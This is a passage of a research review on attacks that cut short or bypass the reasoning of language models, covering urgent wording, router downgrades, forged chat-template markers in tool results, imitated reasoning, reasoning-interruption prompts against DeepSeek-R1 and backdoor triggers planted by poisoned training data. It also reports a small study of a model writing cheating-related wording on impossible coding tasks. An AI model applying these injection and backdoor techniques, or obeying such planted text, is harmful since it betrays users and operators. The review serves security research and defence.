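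Larger models were more susceptible to instructions to hurry in some families, but not in all. The larger gpt-oss-120b panicked in 52.8% of cases, against 30.7% for the 20b version. Among the R1 distillations based on Llama, the 70B model followed the instruction to hurry more closely than the 8B model. Three sizes of Qwen3 showed no clear trend, and Mistral's Magistral hardly changed how much it wrote. Zaremba and colleagues had found the reverse with OpenAI's o1 models, where the smaller one lost more of its reasoning. A speculative explanation for the gpt-oss and Llama results is that a model that follows instructions better may also follow a harmful instruction to hurry.

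An attacker would struggle to reproduce this set-up. In the formula for the probability of the closing token, the attacker's text is part of the prompt, $x$, whereas Wu and colleagues changed the reasoning itself, the $r$'s. When the reasoning includes a promise to finish promptly, the closing token is likely to follow soon. Someone who plants text in a web page can't write in the model's voice inside its thinking block or add a rule about interruptions to the system prompt. The experiment therefore shows how much a model can lose once its reasoning commits it to hurrying, but not how easily an outsider could bring this about. Wu and colleagues mention that attackers might exploit such behaviour, but they did not test any attacks.

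They also could not run the full test on closed models, because the developers don't let customers edit the reasoning. Instead, they switched off the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini and asked it to write its thinking in a labelled part of its answer. Panic appeared there too, although they warn that this is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

### Emergencies that don't stop the reasoning

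A prompt can describe an urgent situation without asking for a quick answer. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) combined ten algebra problems with 15 descriptions of the user's circumstances, from waiting in a noisy airport to falling with a parachute that has failed to open. After each description, the user changed the subject and asked for help with the problem.

Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, refused to do the algebra more often as the danger to the user grew, up to almost 80% of the time in the worst situations. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, almost never refused and got more than 90% of the problems right. Reasoning models sometimes spent up to 15 seconds calculating while the user described dying. A system prompt instructing them to put the user's safety above everything else had little effect on the strongest of them.

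Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers teaches models never to abandon a problem they can solve, though they acknowledge that they can't prove this. GPT-4.1-nano, which is not a reasoning model, also ignored the emergencies, so this behavior isn't unique to reasoning models.

Describing a disaster did not make these models stop reasoning, although a direct request to hurry made some of them stop. But most of the descriptions never asked for speed, and a few implied that the user had time to spare. Lanzeray and colleagues also report only that reasoning did not drop to zero, so it may still have shortened modestly, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

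### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the effect of losing some reasoning depends on how much the task needs. QwQ wrote nearly 800 tokens on a common-sense question and could lose 100 of them without making more mistakes. On GPQA it lost about 500 but still had more than 6,300 left. A model that rushes to answer 30% of the way through an AIME problem may skip everything it had yet to work out.

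Models rushed in one study but apparently not in the other, and the two studies differed in where the urgent words appeared. Difficulty doesn't explain the result, because Wang and colleagues found the smallest percentage cuts in reasoning on the hardest questions, as if the models were adjusting for difficulty. When a user's remark comes at the start, the model can weigh it against the problem and other considerations as it works. The message in the speed-up test came immediately before the next token and read like a decision the model had already made.

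The published averages could also hide some responses in which the model skipped its reasoning entirely. QwQ's 7.5% cut on GPQA would look the same whether every response became slightly shorter or about one in 13 lost all its reasoning and the rest did not change.

All these studies measured accuracy or behaviour rather than resistance to attack, and accuracy is a poor substitute for resistance. A model told to hurry might solve a science problem correctly but skip the step where it would have noticed planted instructions. A model that fails an AIME problem after ten tokens of reasoning might still need no more than ten to refuse an obviously harmful request.

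The Posterior Attack rarely worked on gpt-oss-20b when the model reasoned for 484 tokens, but it usually worked at 55. A plain instruction that cut the 484 tokens by a fifth would leave 387, still much closer to 484 than to 55, so the ordinary effect of urgent wording probably matters little in a case like this. The occasional complete collapse in reasoning could matter a great deal, because it could leave 55 tokens or fewer.

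### Urgency can persuade without shortening anything

If a jailbreak starts to work after an attacker adds an urgent plea, the plea may have shortened the model's reasoning. It may also have given the model a reason to comply, for instance by making the request look like an emergency in which refusing would do harm. A model persuaded this way could reason at its usual length and still reach the wrong conclusion.

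In one negotiation experiment, wording about time changed a model's decisions but not the length of its reasoning. For *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a manager and a job candidate who had to agree on a contract within four to six minutes. Some pairs learnt the time limit only at the start, and others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%.

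The countdown did not shorten the agents' reasoning, which averaged 65 tokens per message without it and 67 with it. Offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but agents who could see the countdown were much more willing to accept them.

GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning to shorten, also reached a deal more often with the countdown (72.0% of negotiations) than without it (44.7%). But only five of the ten model configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

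A countdown also gives agents useful information, since it is sensible to accept a decent offer before time runs out. To see whether the number mattered, the researchers replaced it with a general reminder that the deadline was close. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached even more deals with the reminder than with the countdown, so the words evidently did more than tell the agents how many seconds they had.

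In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, then varied the tone of a follow-up message. Thinking was switched off. Wording associated with cheating appeared in none of 20 responses after a calm message, three after an urgent one, and 11 after one that explicitly allowed a narrow shortcut.

This is weak evidence that urgency itself persuades a model to cheat. The difference between three out of 20 and none could easily be chance, and Usman identified cheating by searching for keywords. The urgent message also included a request for something that worked on the visible test inputs, which itself encourages cheating. But none of the conditions had a thinking block, so any effect of the wording can't have come from shortening one.

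### A control that separates the two

To find out how an urgent text works, researchers need to hold the length of the reasoning fixed and vary the wording. Let $u$ be the urgent wording and $n$ a neutral wording of about the same length, and let $L_u$ and $L_n$ be the reasoning lengths they normally produce. Write $P(w, L)$ for the attack success rate with wording $w$ and reasoning length $L$. The total effect of urgency then splits into two parts:

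$$P(u, L_u) - P(n, L_n) = \underbrace{[P(u, L_u) - P(u, L_n)]}_{\text{shortening}} + \underbrace{[P(u, L_n) - P(n, L_n)]}_{\text{persuasion}}.$$

The only quantity here that an ordinary experiment doesn't supply is $P(u, L_n)$, the success rate when the model reads the urgent text but reasons for as long as it would have without it. Here is an invented example:

| | 500 tokens of reasoning | 800 tokens of reasoning |
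|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 14% | 10% |
| Urgent wording | 30% | 25% |

For example, a model might write 800 tokens of reasoning after the neutral wording and 500 after the urgent one, while urgency raises the attack's success rate from 10% to 30%. If restoring the missing 300 tokens lowers the rate only to 25%, shortening accounts for 5 of the 20 percentage points and persuasion for the other 15.

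The remaining cell, 14%, helps check whether wording and length interact. Cutting the reasoning to 500 tokens with neutral wording adds 4 points, close to the 5 that shortening added with the urgent wording. If these numbers were far apart, no single division of the 20 points between wording and length would be right, because the effect of one would depend on the other. Urgency might, for example, have little effect on a model that reasons at length and a large effect on one that barely reasons.

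Budget forcing can fix the length of the thinking block, but the model may still reason elsewhere. When Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning early on hard problems, the models often continued in the answer, which sometimes grew to ten times its usual length. Experimenters therefore have to count the working in both places. A response with 500 tokens in the thinking block and another 2,000 tokens of working in the answer contains 2,500 tokens of reasoning.

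Researchers could also vary the message instead of forcing the length of the reasoning. They could pair urgency with a request for great care, and a relaxed tone with a request for only the answer. Pressure is the more likely cause if attacks succeed with the first message, and brevity if they succeed with the second. This method lets the model reason naturally, though the two instructions may affect more than length.

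The distinction matters to operators because the defences differ. Detecting unusually short reasoning won't reveal an attack that persuades the model without shortening its reasoning, and allowing more reasoning helps only if the model uses it to question the urgent claim.

### Wording that acts on a router

When a router chooses which model answers, urgent wording may prevent reasoning by sending the request to a model that doesn't reason first. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes such a router in ChatGPT. It sends each request either to a fast model, which answers most questions, or to a slower reasoning model. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools it needs and the user's explicit intent, such as asking the system to think hard. Presumably, asking for a quick answer can make the router more likely to choose the fast model.

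OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as which answers users prefer, when they switch models and how often the answers are correct. Because these signals reward good service, the router might learn to send users who say they are in a hurry to the fast model, and the signals would not specifically train it to check whether the hurry is genuine.

The system card also shows what an attacker might gain. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and had automated graders check the responses of each model separately. Converted from its scores for safe responses, the shares of unsafe ones were:

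| Type of request | Reasoning model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

The fast model resisted most of these jailbreaks, but it failed several times as often as the reasoning model, and about 50 times as often on violence. Previous models showed a similar pattern. o3 gave unsafe responses 1.5% of the time on non-violent crime, and GPT-4o 6.3%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their training. This hardly matters to an attacker, since a successful downgrade gives him the weaker model either way.

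Less than two weeks after the release, Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security services, claimed that attackers could do this. Its *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) calls ChatGPT's routing a "fatal flaw" and asserts that just a few words can send a request to a cheaper, less secure model. The gap in OpenAI's figures makes the idea plausible. But Adversa AI has an interest in alarming potential customers, and a jailbreak that works with a few added words doesn't show which model answered. The words might have persuaded the reasoning model or shortened its thinking. A convincing test would record the router's choice with and without the added words and compare success rates on the same harmful requests.

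SecurityWeek's article *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* went further, suggesting that a query might end up with GPT-3.5, a much older model. The system card lists only four models that the router can send queries to: the fast model, the reasoning model and a smaller version of each, which takes over once a user reaches their usage limit.

Even a reliable downgrade would be of limited use to some attackers. A user who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT gains little from fooling the router if he can select the fast model himself. Developers who call the reasoning model directly through OpenAI's API don't use the router, so the trick can't affect them. And if the router chooses a model when the user's message arrives, an injection on a web page that the model opens later comes too late. Systems that route based on text from outsiders are exposed, such as a service that forwards incoming emails to an AI assistant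 and lets a router decide how much reasoning to use on each one.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. A combined model has no separate router to manipulate, but something still has to determine how much reasoning each request gets. If the model does this based on its input text, urgent wording can directly affect the amount of reasoning, as it did in the open models.

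## Formatting, switches and planted triggers that end the thinking early

Asking a model not to think often fails, as it did with four of the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested. It fails because the model still starts its turn with an open thinking block, which it was trained to fill. An attacker may do better with text that looks like a finished thinking block. In the model's training data, an answer always follows the end of a thinking block, so a model that treats the fake block as real will probably start answering.

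### From a message to a continuation

The model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens. The software around the model first joins the messages into a single text using a chat template, a fixed pattern that puts markers around each message to show who wrote it and where it ends. The template finishes by opening a turn for the model. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an id number. Each id corresponds to a vector, a list of numbers that the model learnt in training and takes as its input at that position.

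A model usually starts reasoning when the sequence ends just after a thinking block has opened, but if the operator's software also adds the closing token, the model will probably start its answer instead. Qwen3's software setting for turning thinking off works this way. A request to hurry can only make the closing token more likely, whereas this setting closes the block before the model generates anything.

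An attacker can rarely write in that position. Their text arrives in a user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of a web search. The template then adds its own markers and opens a new turn for the model. A forged ending therefore comes before the real beginning of the thinking, and it works only if the model treats it as genuine or copies it into its own turn.

The tokenizer also affects what the model receives. A reserved token normally has a single id. When an attacker types its characters, the tokenizer may convert them to that id or split them into several ordinary tokens, and the logs look identical in both cases.

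### Real reserved tokens and the same characters as ordinary text

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They forged the markers that separate turns rather than the token that closes a thinking block, so their study tests the general principle behind such forgeries.

In their experiments, the attacker controls the text of one tool result. The forged text closes the tool's turn, opens a system turn with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user turn. The attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker named. The researchers used 800 cases from InjecAgent, a set of tests for prompt injection. The attacker's instruction was to call a harmful tool in 400 cases and to steal data in the other 400.

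Breaking the markers into ordinary tokens makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might affect the model by itself. As a control, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved tokens and broke up ordinary words elsewhere until both prompts had the same length. They call the remaining difference the identity gap:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{reserved, length matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{ordinary text}),$$

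where ASR is the attack success rate. These are the results for harmful tools, with each model reasoning as it normally does:

| Model | Role labels in plain words | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as reserved tokens, length matched | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 60.0 |
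| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 58.6 |

GLM-4.5 followed an injected instruction 71.1% of the time when reserved tokens introduced it, but never when plain words introduced the same instruction.

Most of the attack's effect came from the reserved tokens on three of the four models, but mainly from the characters on Qwen3-8B. On that model, capitalising the first letter of each marker in the ordinary-token version made the attack 39 percentage points less effective.

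An earlier study had found no such effect on Qwen3-8B. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues argue that this probability was too close to its maximum to show much change. When they counted successful attacks instead, the same splitting lowered the attacker's success rate by 54 points.

They also replaced only the vector at each marker. On Llama-3.1, the vector of the most similar ordinary token worked as well as the reserved one (98.4% against 98.2%), but the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces reached only 58.4%. Their explanation is that reserved markers appear in later training only where a real turn begins or ends, so the vector becomes a learnt signal that new instructions follow. Consistent with this, in all three pairs they tested, the model trained to follow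 instructions responded more strongly to the reserved markers than the version without that training.

### When reasoning helps the attacker

Zhan and colleagues then repeated the Qwen3-8B test with reasoning suppressed:

| Forged markers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved tokens, length matched | 83.4% | about 86% |
| Ordinary text | 75.3% | 35.8% |
| Identity gap (points) | 8.1 | 49.8 |

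The attack in ordinary text was less than half as successful without reasoning. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the model has to infer from such text that a new turn has begun, and often does so in its reasoning. With the reserved tokens, it acts on the instruction without needing to reason first.

An attacker who forged turn markers in ordinary text and also stopped this model from reasoning would therefore weaken his own attack. If his markers reached the model as reserved tokens, stopping the reasoning would gain him only two or three points, so reasoning gave the model little protection in either case.

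The same pattern appeared in the data-stealing cases and on the larger Qwen3-32B. For GLM-4.5, Zhan and colleagues report it only "in relative terms", which presumably means that the ordinary-text attack's success rate was a smaller fraction of the reserved-token attack's when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the ordinary-text attack succeeded 11.1% of the time, so its decline could have widened the 60-point gap by at most 11 points.

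The study doesn't show whether a forged closing token would make a model think less, because the researchers forged other markers and counted tool calls instead of reasoning tokens. It also covers only open models whose operators control the tokenizer and can filter out reserved tokens.

### Imitating the model's reasoning

An attacker can also imitate the content of a thinking block. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents text that resembled the model's own deliberation. This worked on large open models, but the same malicious goal written in an ordinary user's voice never succeeded. Adding thinking tags around the text helped or hurt depending on the model, but it made agents less likely to disclose the injection. Illendula and colleagues aimed to steer the agents, not to shorten their reasoning, so the result is evidence that models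 are more likely to act on text in their own style, but not that such text stops them from thinking.

A model's resistance to an attack can depend on where the text is placed, too. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) compares jailbreaks placed in the user's input with jailbreaks placed inside the thinking. Among distillations of DeepSeek-R1, larger models resisted better when the attack was in the input, but the smallest models in each family did best when it was in the thinking. Testing only the user's message could therefore give a misleading picture of which model is safer. Outsiders may also be able to get harmful text into the thinking, because some models search the web or run code while they reason.

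### DeepSeek-R1 and the missing answer

The best-known case of text disrupting the end of a model's thinking was discovered by accident. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) were testing whether models notice a small error in reasoning they are given. They had DeepSeek-R1 multiply two large numbers, changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, and gave the altered reasoning back to R1 as its previous thought. R1 adopted the wrong product.

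The altered reasoning also made models write markedly fewer tokens and sometimes take over 60% less time, apparently because they accepted the result with little checking. On word problems, however, OpenAI's o3-mini took longer than usual and resisted the false results better than R1. This resembles a think-less attack, since outside text shortened the reasoning and the answer was wrong. But the researchers used only six word problems and didn't test whether restoring the lost reasoning improved the answers.

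On some word problems, R1 returned no answer. Sending R1 its own reasoning unchanged could have the same effect, so the altered digit did not matter. Cui and colleagues give no exact rate but call the probability extremely high for the problems they chose. They compare reasoning times for only three of the six problems because R1 stopped without answering the others.

They named this "thinking stopped", which is slightly misleading because R1 still wrote a fairly complete chain of reasoning. Only the answer was missing, so a program that called the model received an empty string.

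### A shorter attack and a mistaken explanation

These word problems could require prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which made the attack expensive. Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, found that reasoning about simple arithmetic also worked, although the earlier paper had suggested it rarely would. They generated random sums, had R1 solve them, sent the reasoning back, and kept each piece of reasoning that produced an empty answer. Finding one took an average of 1.25 attempts.

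The researchers collected 100 such prompts and used another language model to shorten them to about 60% of their original length. Shortening made the multiplication and division prompts less effective but improved the subtraction prompts, which then worked in 49 of 75 attempts (65.33%). The researchers couldn't explain this difference.

They proposed that the answers were empty because the attack made the model produce its closing token too early. If this had been right, the model would have skipped its reasoning entirely and written the answer straight away, and the software would have filed that answer as reasoning, leaving nothing to return to the user.

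Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested this account and found it wrong. They designed prompts that did make R1 write the closing token early. The thinking block ended there, and the rest of the reasoning appeared in the answer. The original attack had produced the opposite result, a full thinking block and no answer.

They also checked whether the text in the thinking block was a misplaced answer. They set a very low limit on answer length, which should have cut the text short if it was an answer. Its length hardly changed, so it was real reasoning.

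For the remaining experiment, Cui and Zuo took the reasoning from a successful attack and asked the model to continue it. The model added nothing. When they put the token that closes the thinking after the same reasoning, the model wrote a coherent answer. They conclude that the model had left out the closing token, rather than producing it too early, and had ended its response where it should have moved from thinking to answering.

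So the attack does not meet the definition of a think-less attack. It denies the user service, which can break an application that relies on the model, but an empty answer contains nothing harmful.

The attack was also less practical than it had seemed. Cui, Cai and Wang tested the attack text alone, assuming that a user's own prompt would make little difference because the attack text was so much longer. Cui and Zuo compressed one attack to 723 tokens that worked reliably on their own, but the attack failed when they put a normal user prompt in front, as in a real injection.

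### Reasoning that spills into the answer

Cui and Zuo then used the spillover they had discovered to build an attack of only 109 tokens. The injected text makes the model write the closing token near the start of its thinking and includes a vague, difficult question that leads to lengthy reasoning. This reasoning fills the space for the answer until it reaches the length limit. On 50 questions from each of three datasets, the answer lacked the correct result in up to 96.33% of cases on average.

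Most of the thinking blocks contained fewer than 50 tokens, but the model continued to reason at length in its answer. Its total reasoning across the two fell little, if at all. A chart of only the thinking-block lengths would therefore make the think-less attack look very effective when it wasn't.

R1 also behaved differently depending on who hosted it. The marker that caused the spillover on DeepSeek's own service had no effect on Tencent Yuanbao or Volcano Engine, where R1 responded to a different marker. An attacker therefore has to know which service hosts the model as well as which model it is.

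Cui and Zuo make one claim about harmful output, that the spillover can be used as a highly effective jailbreak. Earlier research had found that R1's reasoning was less safe than its answers, so they used the spillover to move unsafe reasoning into the answer, where the user could read it. Their main text gives examples but no success rate. In one group of examples, an ordinary jailbreak had already produced the harmful content, and the attack only removed the legal and ethical warnings that followed it. Because the attack exposes reasoning rather than preventing it, we can learn little from it about whether a model that reasons less is easier to jailbreak.

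### Triggers planted during training

Zhu and colleagues removed the reasoning itself by changing the model. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They used 200 poisoned examples, each with a question that ended in the trigger and an answer without any reasoning. Another 200 examples had no trigger and kept their reasoning, so that the model would behave normally without the trigger. In the main tests, the trigger was a short everyday question that few people would find suspicious.

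They trained the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy example responses. Direct preference optimisation teaches it to prefer one response in a pair, and for triggered questions the preferred response was the one without reasoning.

| Model | Empty thinking blocks, fine-tuning | Average output | Empty thinking blocks, preference training | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
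| R1 distillation, 7B | 97.7% | 18 tokens | 100.0% | 197 tokens |
| R1 distillation, 14B | 94.6% | 273 tokens | 99.8% | 641 tokens |
| R1 distillation, 32B | 92.9% | 70 tokens | 96.9% | 415 tokens |
| QwQ, 32B | 94.7% | 10 tokens | 97.6% | 13 tokens |
| Marco-o1, 7B | 97.4% | 9 tokens | 100.0% | 25 tokens |

The trigger emptied the thinking block in 92.9% to 100% of cases. Without it, the models still reasoned in at least 96.4% of their responses, so an operator who tried a few ordinary questions would probably notice nothing wrong.

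Output length limits how much reasoning a model could have moved into its answer. QwQ wrote 10 to 13 tokens in total, so it had almost no room to reason there. After preference training, the 14B distilled model left nearly every thinking block empty but wrote 641 tokens on average, so it may have done some of its reasoning in the answer.

A later edition of the paper adds a version of the attack that needs no training. According to *Rethinking Reasoning*, the attacker adds a specially constructed suffix to the prompt, and the model answers without intermediate steps. In a talk about this work, *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*, Wu (2025) uses "unthinking vulnerability" to mean that attackers can easily bypass a model's thinking. He reports high success rates for both versions. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) likewise finds that simple attacks can defeat safeguards that depend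 on a model's reasoning.

The two versions of Zhu and colleagues' attack suit different attackers. Planting a backdoor requires training the model before the victim uses it, for example by publishing a poisoned copy of an open model or by using a company's fine-tuning service. *Rethinking Reasoning* describes this as a severe practical limitation, since developers usually restrict access to their training. However, if the trigger is an everyday phrase, a user can set off the backdoor by accident, without the attacker's involvement.

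In the training-free version, the attacker only needs to get a suffix into the prompt of a model that is already running. Finding the suffix is harder, because the attacker must optimise it against a model, which usually requires access to the model's internals. Open models are therefore the easiest targets.

Both versions also undermine defences that inspect a model's reasoning for faulty or harmful logic. *Rethinking Reasoning* points out that these defences have nothing to examine when the reasoning is missing.

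### Who can operate a thinking switch

Developers have built and documented several ways to turn thinking off, and an attacker might use one instead of finding a vulnerability. This works only if the attacker can get text into the place where the switch is set.

| Switch | Operator of the system | User of the system | Outsider whose text the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting sent with the request | Yes | Only if the application offers it | No |
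| Empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn | Yes | Usually not, but can imitate one in a message | Can only imitate one |
| Command written in a message | Yes | Yes, unless the software removes it | Can copy it, with uncertain effect |
| Separate models with and without thinking | Yes | Only if the application offers a choice | Only by fooling a router |

A setting sent with the request is hard to attack if it stays out of the text the model reads. But if the software turns the setting into words in the prompt, as it does for GLM-4.6V-Flash, an attacker may be able to copy those words.

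Thinking switches that users can type as commands in their messages are the most exposed to attack. A user who wants to jailbreak a system built on Qwen3 can type its command for turning thinking off, although the jailbreak still has to work on the model without reasoning. An operator can prevent this by deleting the command from incoming messages. Encoding reserved tokens as ordinary text wouldn't help, because the command is already ordinary text.

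An outsider who plants the command on a web page is in a weaker position, because Qwen3 learnt to obey it in a user's query and would receive the planted copy in a tool result. It is worth testing whether the copy would work anyway, since Qwen3-8B responded strongly to forged markers, which have the characters of a real marker but not the reserved token.

Some developers provide separate thinking and non-thinking models instead of a switch. The two variants of OLMo 3.1, for example, have different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a command in a prompt can't turn one into the other. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had to leave OLMo 3.1 out of its comparison of thinking and non-thinking modes because the weights differ.

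The four models in that comparison did have a switch, but whether thinking was on or off, they relied on sources with impossible statistics about as much as on sources with valid ones. An attacker who wanted them to believe made-up figures would have had no reason to turn thinking off.

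## Whether shorter reasoning makes a model less safe

Longer reasoning protected OpenAI's o1 models against most attacks. Researchers have since run similar tests on open models, with conflicting results. Longer reasoning helped these models ignore planted instructions and keep secrets. But it did little to stop them from complying with harmful requests, and some complied more often when they reasoned.

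### Longer reasoning helped open models follow explicit rules

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025) extended the o1 compute curves to 12 open models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing to set budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens.

They first tested prompt injection on 500 prompts, each with a task, some text to work on and an unrelated question inserted into that text. In one example, the model had to explain the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law against accounting fraud, using a paragraph that ended by asking what books are mainly made of. The model passed if it ignored the question about books. QwQ-32B passed about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

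The second test was prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal confidential text from its instructions. Each of the 570 cases contained a secret passcode. QwQ-32B kept the passcode secret about 60% of the time at the smallest reasoning budget and 80% at the largest.

For the third test, the researchers sent the models 450 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The token budget made little difference to how often the models refused. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000.

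On these figures, an attacker who cut QwQ-32B's reasoning from 16,000 tokens to 100 would raise the success rate from 25% to 65% for injection and from 20% to 40% for extraction. Budget forcing resembles a think-less attack more closely than a low reasoning setting does, although here the researchers, rather than an attacker, shortened the reasoning.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the prompts. In the first two tests, the prompts contained explicit rules, such as not to follow any instructions in the data, and a model with more tokens had more opportunity to identify and apply them. In the third test, the prompt contained only the harmful request, so the model had to rely on its training to determine what to refuse.

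### When the attacker can read or use the reasoning

Those results count only the final answer, but some services also show users the reasoning, and anyone who runs an open model can read it. When Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the unwanted content appeared in the reasoning, the trend reversed. A 14B distillation of DeepSeek-R1 resisted injection about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

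The explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose every reasoning token has at least a small probability $q$ of being one that the attacker wants to see. The probability that at least one appears in $L$ tokens is then

$$P(\text{leak}) \ge 1 - (1 - q)^L.$$

If $q$ is 0.0001, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real reasoning may not have a constant minimum risk, but continuing it can't remove what the attacker has already read.

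The harm from unsafe content in the reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants instructions usually cares about the final output, so content that appears only in the reasoning is of little use to them. If a model's reasoning includes "paper" in response to a planted question about books, but its answer leaves the question out, the model has behaved correctly. But a passcode is no longer secret once it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as useful to an attacker there as in the answer.

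Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models call tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by giving open models a format for calling tools inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted the injected calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. This evidence is preliminary, because the models couldn't actually call tools as they reasoned. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

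Longer reasoning helps an attacker who wants to extract a passcode from the model's visible reasoning or trigger a tool call during it. A think-less attack would make his goal harder to reach.

### Attacks that resemble the training data

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) proposes a reason why extra reasoning protects models against some attacks and not others. It starts from a weak result for o1. An o1 model that could read images misclassified 46% of a set of adversarially altered pictures, and still misclassified 39% at the highest compute level shown.

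The hypothesis is that extra compute helps more when the components of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A rule such as "ignore small distortions" helps only if the model still understands the input well enough to apply it. If an attack makes the model mistake a ball for a cube, further reasoning may just build on that mistake.

The researchers compared three image-reading models of the same basic design, which differed in how much their developers had trained them on attacked images. The models classified 200 altered pictures and the 200 originals, choosing from 30 labels each time. They answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

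| Training on attacked images | Altered pictures, immediate answer | Altered pictures, after reasoning | Gain (points) | Gain on original pictures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 | 10.5 |

Reasoning helped the untrained model about half as much on altered pictures as on the originals, while it helped the two trained models about equally on both. The researchers stress that only the trained models made statistically significant gains on altered pictures, but the three models' gains were 13, 19 and 22 pictures, and differences this small between models could be chance.

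Larger models did not do better, although their test used 1,000 labels instead of 30. On altered pictures, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained half a point from reasoning and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained five, but neither gain was significant.

Another experiment gave clearer results. An attacker with access to the model's internals altered a picture step by step until the model misdescribed the object in it. To defend the model, the researchers added a correct description of the object to the prompt and told the model to trust the text over the picture. They repeated the description as a crude way to add compute. When the attacker could make large alterations, five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed from 25.4 to 63.2 on the heavily trained model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 on the untrained one. The lightly trained model gained more when the attacker could make only small alterations,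 which keep the picture closer to the model's training data.

Because repeating a sentence isn't reasoning, the researchers also tested a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. Forcing it to reason for thousands of tokens made it significantly more robust only after they retrained its image-reading component on attacked pictures.

All of this evidence comes from images, while think-less attacks use text. If the hypothesis carries over to text, shortening a model's reasoning removes the most protection when the main attack is in ordinary language, which the model can read and check against its rules. It makes little difference when the main attack is unlike anything in the model's training, because reasoning wasn't helping much there. The o1 models' weakness to numerically tuned inputs fits this fairly well.

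### Models that were safer without reasoning

Some models refuse harmful requests more reliably when they don't reason at all. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 models with their default reasoning, no reasoning, very short reasoning, and reasoning extended beyond its usual end. The models were safest with no reasoning and least safe with their default reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes no reasoning is safer because it has no unsafe reasoning to lead it to an unsafe answer, so it relies on what they call its instinct for safety. They were surprised that longer reasoning also helped, and suggest that it gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written and correct itself. If both explanations are right, the risk is greatest when the reasoning stops after the model has begun to work on the request but before it has reconsidered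 it.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* with s1-32B, the model Muennighoff and colleagues used to demonstrate budget forcing. The model complied with 51 of 100 harmful requests when it reasoned normally, and with 27 when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder.

On this evidence, a user who suppressed these models' reasoning would make them more likely to refuse a harmful request. Operators still have a reason to leave reasoning on, since without it they would lose the abilities they chose a reasoning model for. Jiang and colleagues treat the constrained reasoning as a drawback of the method and turn to training instead.

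### Refusals that take shape before the reasoning

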